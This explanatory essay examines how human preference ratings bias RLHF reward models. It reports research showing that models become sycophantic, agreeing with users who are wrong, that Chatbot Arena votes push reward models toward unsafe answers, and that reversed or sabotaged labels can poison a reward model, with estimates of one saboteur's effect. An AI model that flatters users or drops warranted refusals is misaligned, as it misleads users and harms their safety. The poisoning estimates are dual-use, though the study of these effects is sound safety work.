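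The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from only a little over 200 people judging 30 pairs. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49.3% to 55.5% and includes an even split. Their significance test for this regression compares the preference with zero, not with 50%.

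The results for "nuanced" also don't fit the explanation. It had the largest increase of any word, yet people chose the abstract with more favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may now put people off because it stands out, as "delve" does. If so, the raters who shaped Llama could have liked a word that later raters did not.

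Even if the 52.4% preference is real, it would have to be greatly amplified to produce the changes in Llama. By the earlier formula, with a penalty strength of 0.1, it would multiply the odds of the favoured text by 2.6, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. A weaker penalty could produce a larger increase, but Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their ratings, so they could not measure the preference's effect.

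*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes another verbal habit, the overuse of sentences built on "Not X", mainly to RLHF. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compares human writing with output from trained models but not with output from models before RLHF. Models may also have learned the habit from advertising copy and motivational posts in their original training text.

### What raters reward

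Researchers who look only for biases they already suspect can miss the others. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that searches preference data without a list of suspects:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a small neural network to describe each difference using a few of 32 recurring features.
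3. Have a language model name each feature by looking at pairs where it is strong.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The features also matched people's written reasons for their choices 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly selected features. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset, and Community Alignment contains ratings from people in five countries.

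| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertain or evasive instead of direct | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, with no criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

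These are correlations, so raters may have liked something that often appears alongside a feature rather than the feature itself. But Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the raters' choices.

The dislike of sustainability is a good example. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found that sustainability was generally irrelevant to the question. Someone who asked for a weekend itinerary and got advice about eco-friendly travel could reasonably prefer the other answer. But a reward model trained on thousands of such choices might mark down sustainability even in answers to questions about it.

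Every rating in that case could be right. Test questions, agreement statistics and expert review would detect no problem, because the error arises only when the reward model generalises from the ratings. Similarly, a rater is right to prefer a direct answer when the facts are known, but Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty. That would be dangerous if a user asked about drug interactions that nobody has studied.

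Raters' preferences can also conflict with what the company wants. On Chatbot Arena, many of the refusals that lost were proper responses to harmful requests, and visitors often voted for an answer containing the unsafe material they had asked for. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, raters preferred answers that didn't go along with violent or illegal requests. A company that mixes the two datasets will train its model on contradictory preferences about safety.

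Movva and colleagues tested how such ratings affect a reward model by training a small one on the Chatbot Arena votes and having it choose the safest of several answers. It was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal won, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, and its performance on other tasks, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

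The researchers altered only the labels, so the result is direct evidence that particular ratings changed a reward model. They did not train a chatbot with either version of it. A reward model that chooses the unsafe answer more than nine times out of ten would be a poor guide for training a chatbot, but a company would probably use other safeguards.

The same votes also affected how models were scored. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the Chatbot Arena scores with the reversed labels, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

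### A liking for agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* reports a modest preference for agreement across three of these datasets. When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

By the earlier formula, even a 59% preference could grow into a strong habit. Cases where the user was wrong are more useful for measuring sycophancy, though. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena's voters choose answers for themselves, whereas Community Alignment sampled people to study differences in values. The researchers suggest that such differences in the task may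 help explain the results.

The training experiment used an LLM judge instead of these human ratings, and tested what happens when the judge's instructions contain a bias.

The researchers started with 3,602 values that had appeared in real conversations with AI and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote scoring instructions for each value without being told about sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Each value also had instructions that favoured its opposite.

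They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each set of instructions, using a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and each answer's score becomes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score for that prompt and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive values more likely. Because of the division by $\sigma$, two answers that score 6.0 and 6.1 produce the same push as two that score 2 and 7. When the answers are otherwise equally good, even a slight preference for agreement can determine which one the model learns from.

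After 1,000 training steps, models trained toward the 20 values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained toward their opposites. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. A model trained with neutral instructions scored 37.9%.

The effect went in the same direction for all 20 values, which would be very unlikely by chance, but the researchers had chosen the values to produce this effect. With 20 randomly selected values, some sets of instructions increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a few sentences of well-meant guidance can make a model more sycophantic, but not that they usually do.

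A model can also become more sycophantic without any training. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so real users' profiles may have a different effect. But a company that adds memory and new ratings in the same update, as OpenAI did in April 2025, can't assume that the ratings caused any increase in flattery that follows.

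### Tracing a preference to particular ratings

A company that finds a bias in its reward model can try to identify the ratings responsible. It could remove one rating, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for every rating would take far too long. Min and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining:

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

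The last term, $\nabla \ell_i$, describes how rating *i* shifts the reward model's parameters. $H$ accounts for how much the other ratings limit that shift. $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ describes how changing the parameters would affect the model's loss on a small set of comparisons that the company trusts. If $I_i$ is positive, giving rating *i* more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

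To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and planted systematic errors in them. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another. The trusted sets contained comparisons in which the better answer was short or unsycophantic.

A randomly chosen planted error had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen other label 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy. Other ways of scoring suspicious labels reached about 60%. Influence functions also outperformed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although newer models might do better.

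Next, they looked for errors that the original raters had made. People checked the 100 labels that did most harm according to the trusted set of short answers, along with 100 labels selected at random:

| | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method found more than three times as many wrong labels as random checking did, and many of them probably reflected the same preference for length. But a company should not reverse every label the method flags, because 38 of the 100 flagged labels were right. The paper's acknowledgements credit only two people with the survey's labels, so some of those judgments could be wrong.

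The method worked with as few as 50 trusted comparisons, so a pharmacist who judged 50 pairs of answers about drugs might help a company search 100,000 ratings for a shared mistake. Compressing that many ratings takes about 11 hours, after which the search takes a minute and a half. The company could reuse the compressed data for a new question, but it would need a new set of trusted comparisons.

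But the trusted set has to match the problem. When Min and colleagues used comparisons from HelpSteer2 instead of Anthropic's data, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%. If the pharmacist shares the raters' mistake, the method will treat the mistaken ratings as helpful and the correct ones as harmful, just as Dawid–Skene did with the panel of generalists.

Min and colleagues also used the influence scores to correct a simulated non-expert rater who gave the wrong weight to qualities such as correctness and length. The rater's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%. However, it followed the calculated adjustments to its weights exactly, which real raters would find hard to do.

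All these tests trace the effect of ratings on a reward model's scores. Tracing their effect on a chatbot's behaviour would be harder, because that behaviour also depends on the chatbot's original training, other reward signals and the instructions it receives in use.

### How much one rater weighs

The contractor who told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer meant to sabotage the models, but doubted that it mattered much. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the possible effect on a reward model. Suppose that 300 people rate equal numbers of comparisons, and that 299 of them choose the correct answer 80% of the time. If the contractor reverses every judgement, the overall share of correct choices falls from 80% to 79.8%, and the reward gap from 1.39 to 1.37. Choosing at random would have about half the effect.

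The contractor would have far more effect on a specialised subject with few raters. Suppose only three people rate answers about drug interactions. Each can identify the correct answer 80% of the time, but one reverses every judgement and so chooses it only 20% of the time. The overall share of correct choices falls from 80% to 60%, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.41. With one honest rater and one who reverses every judgement, the gap disappears. Having many contractors overall does not protect a company that assigns the specialised work to only a few of them.

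A small number of ratings can also have a large effect if they all concern the same feature. Movva and colleagues changed their reward model's behaviour on safety by reversing only 1,000 labels. At ten minutes per comparison, one person working full-time could produce that many ratings in about four weeks. But the researchers searched the whole dataset for the 1,000 comparisons that mattered most, whereas a contractor has to rate the comparisons they are assigned.

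Ordinary quality controls should also catch a persistent saboteur fairly easily. The Dawid–Skene method could even use a saboteur's ratings, since a person who reliably picks the worse answer reveals which one is better.

The person who writes the guidelines can have much more influence than any single rater. Suppose 300 raters are evenly divided between short and long answers, and a new instruction to value thoroughness leads them to choose the long answer 60% of the time. The reward gap rises from zero to 0.41, a change that no single rater could produce. The raters may also agree more than before, because they are all following the same instruction.
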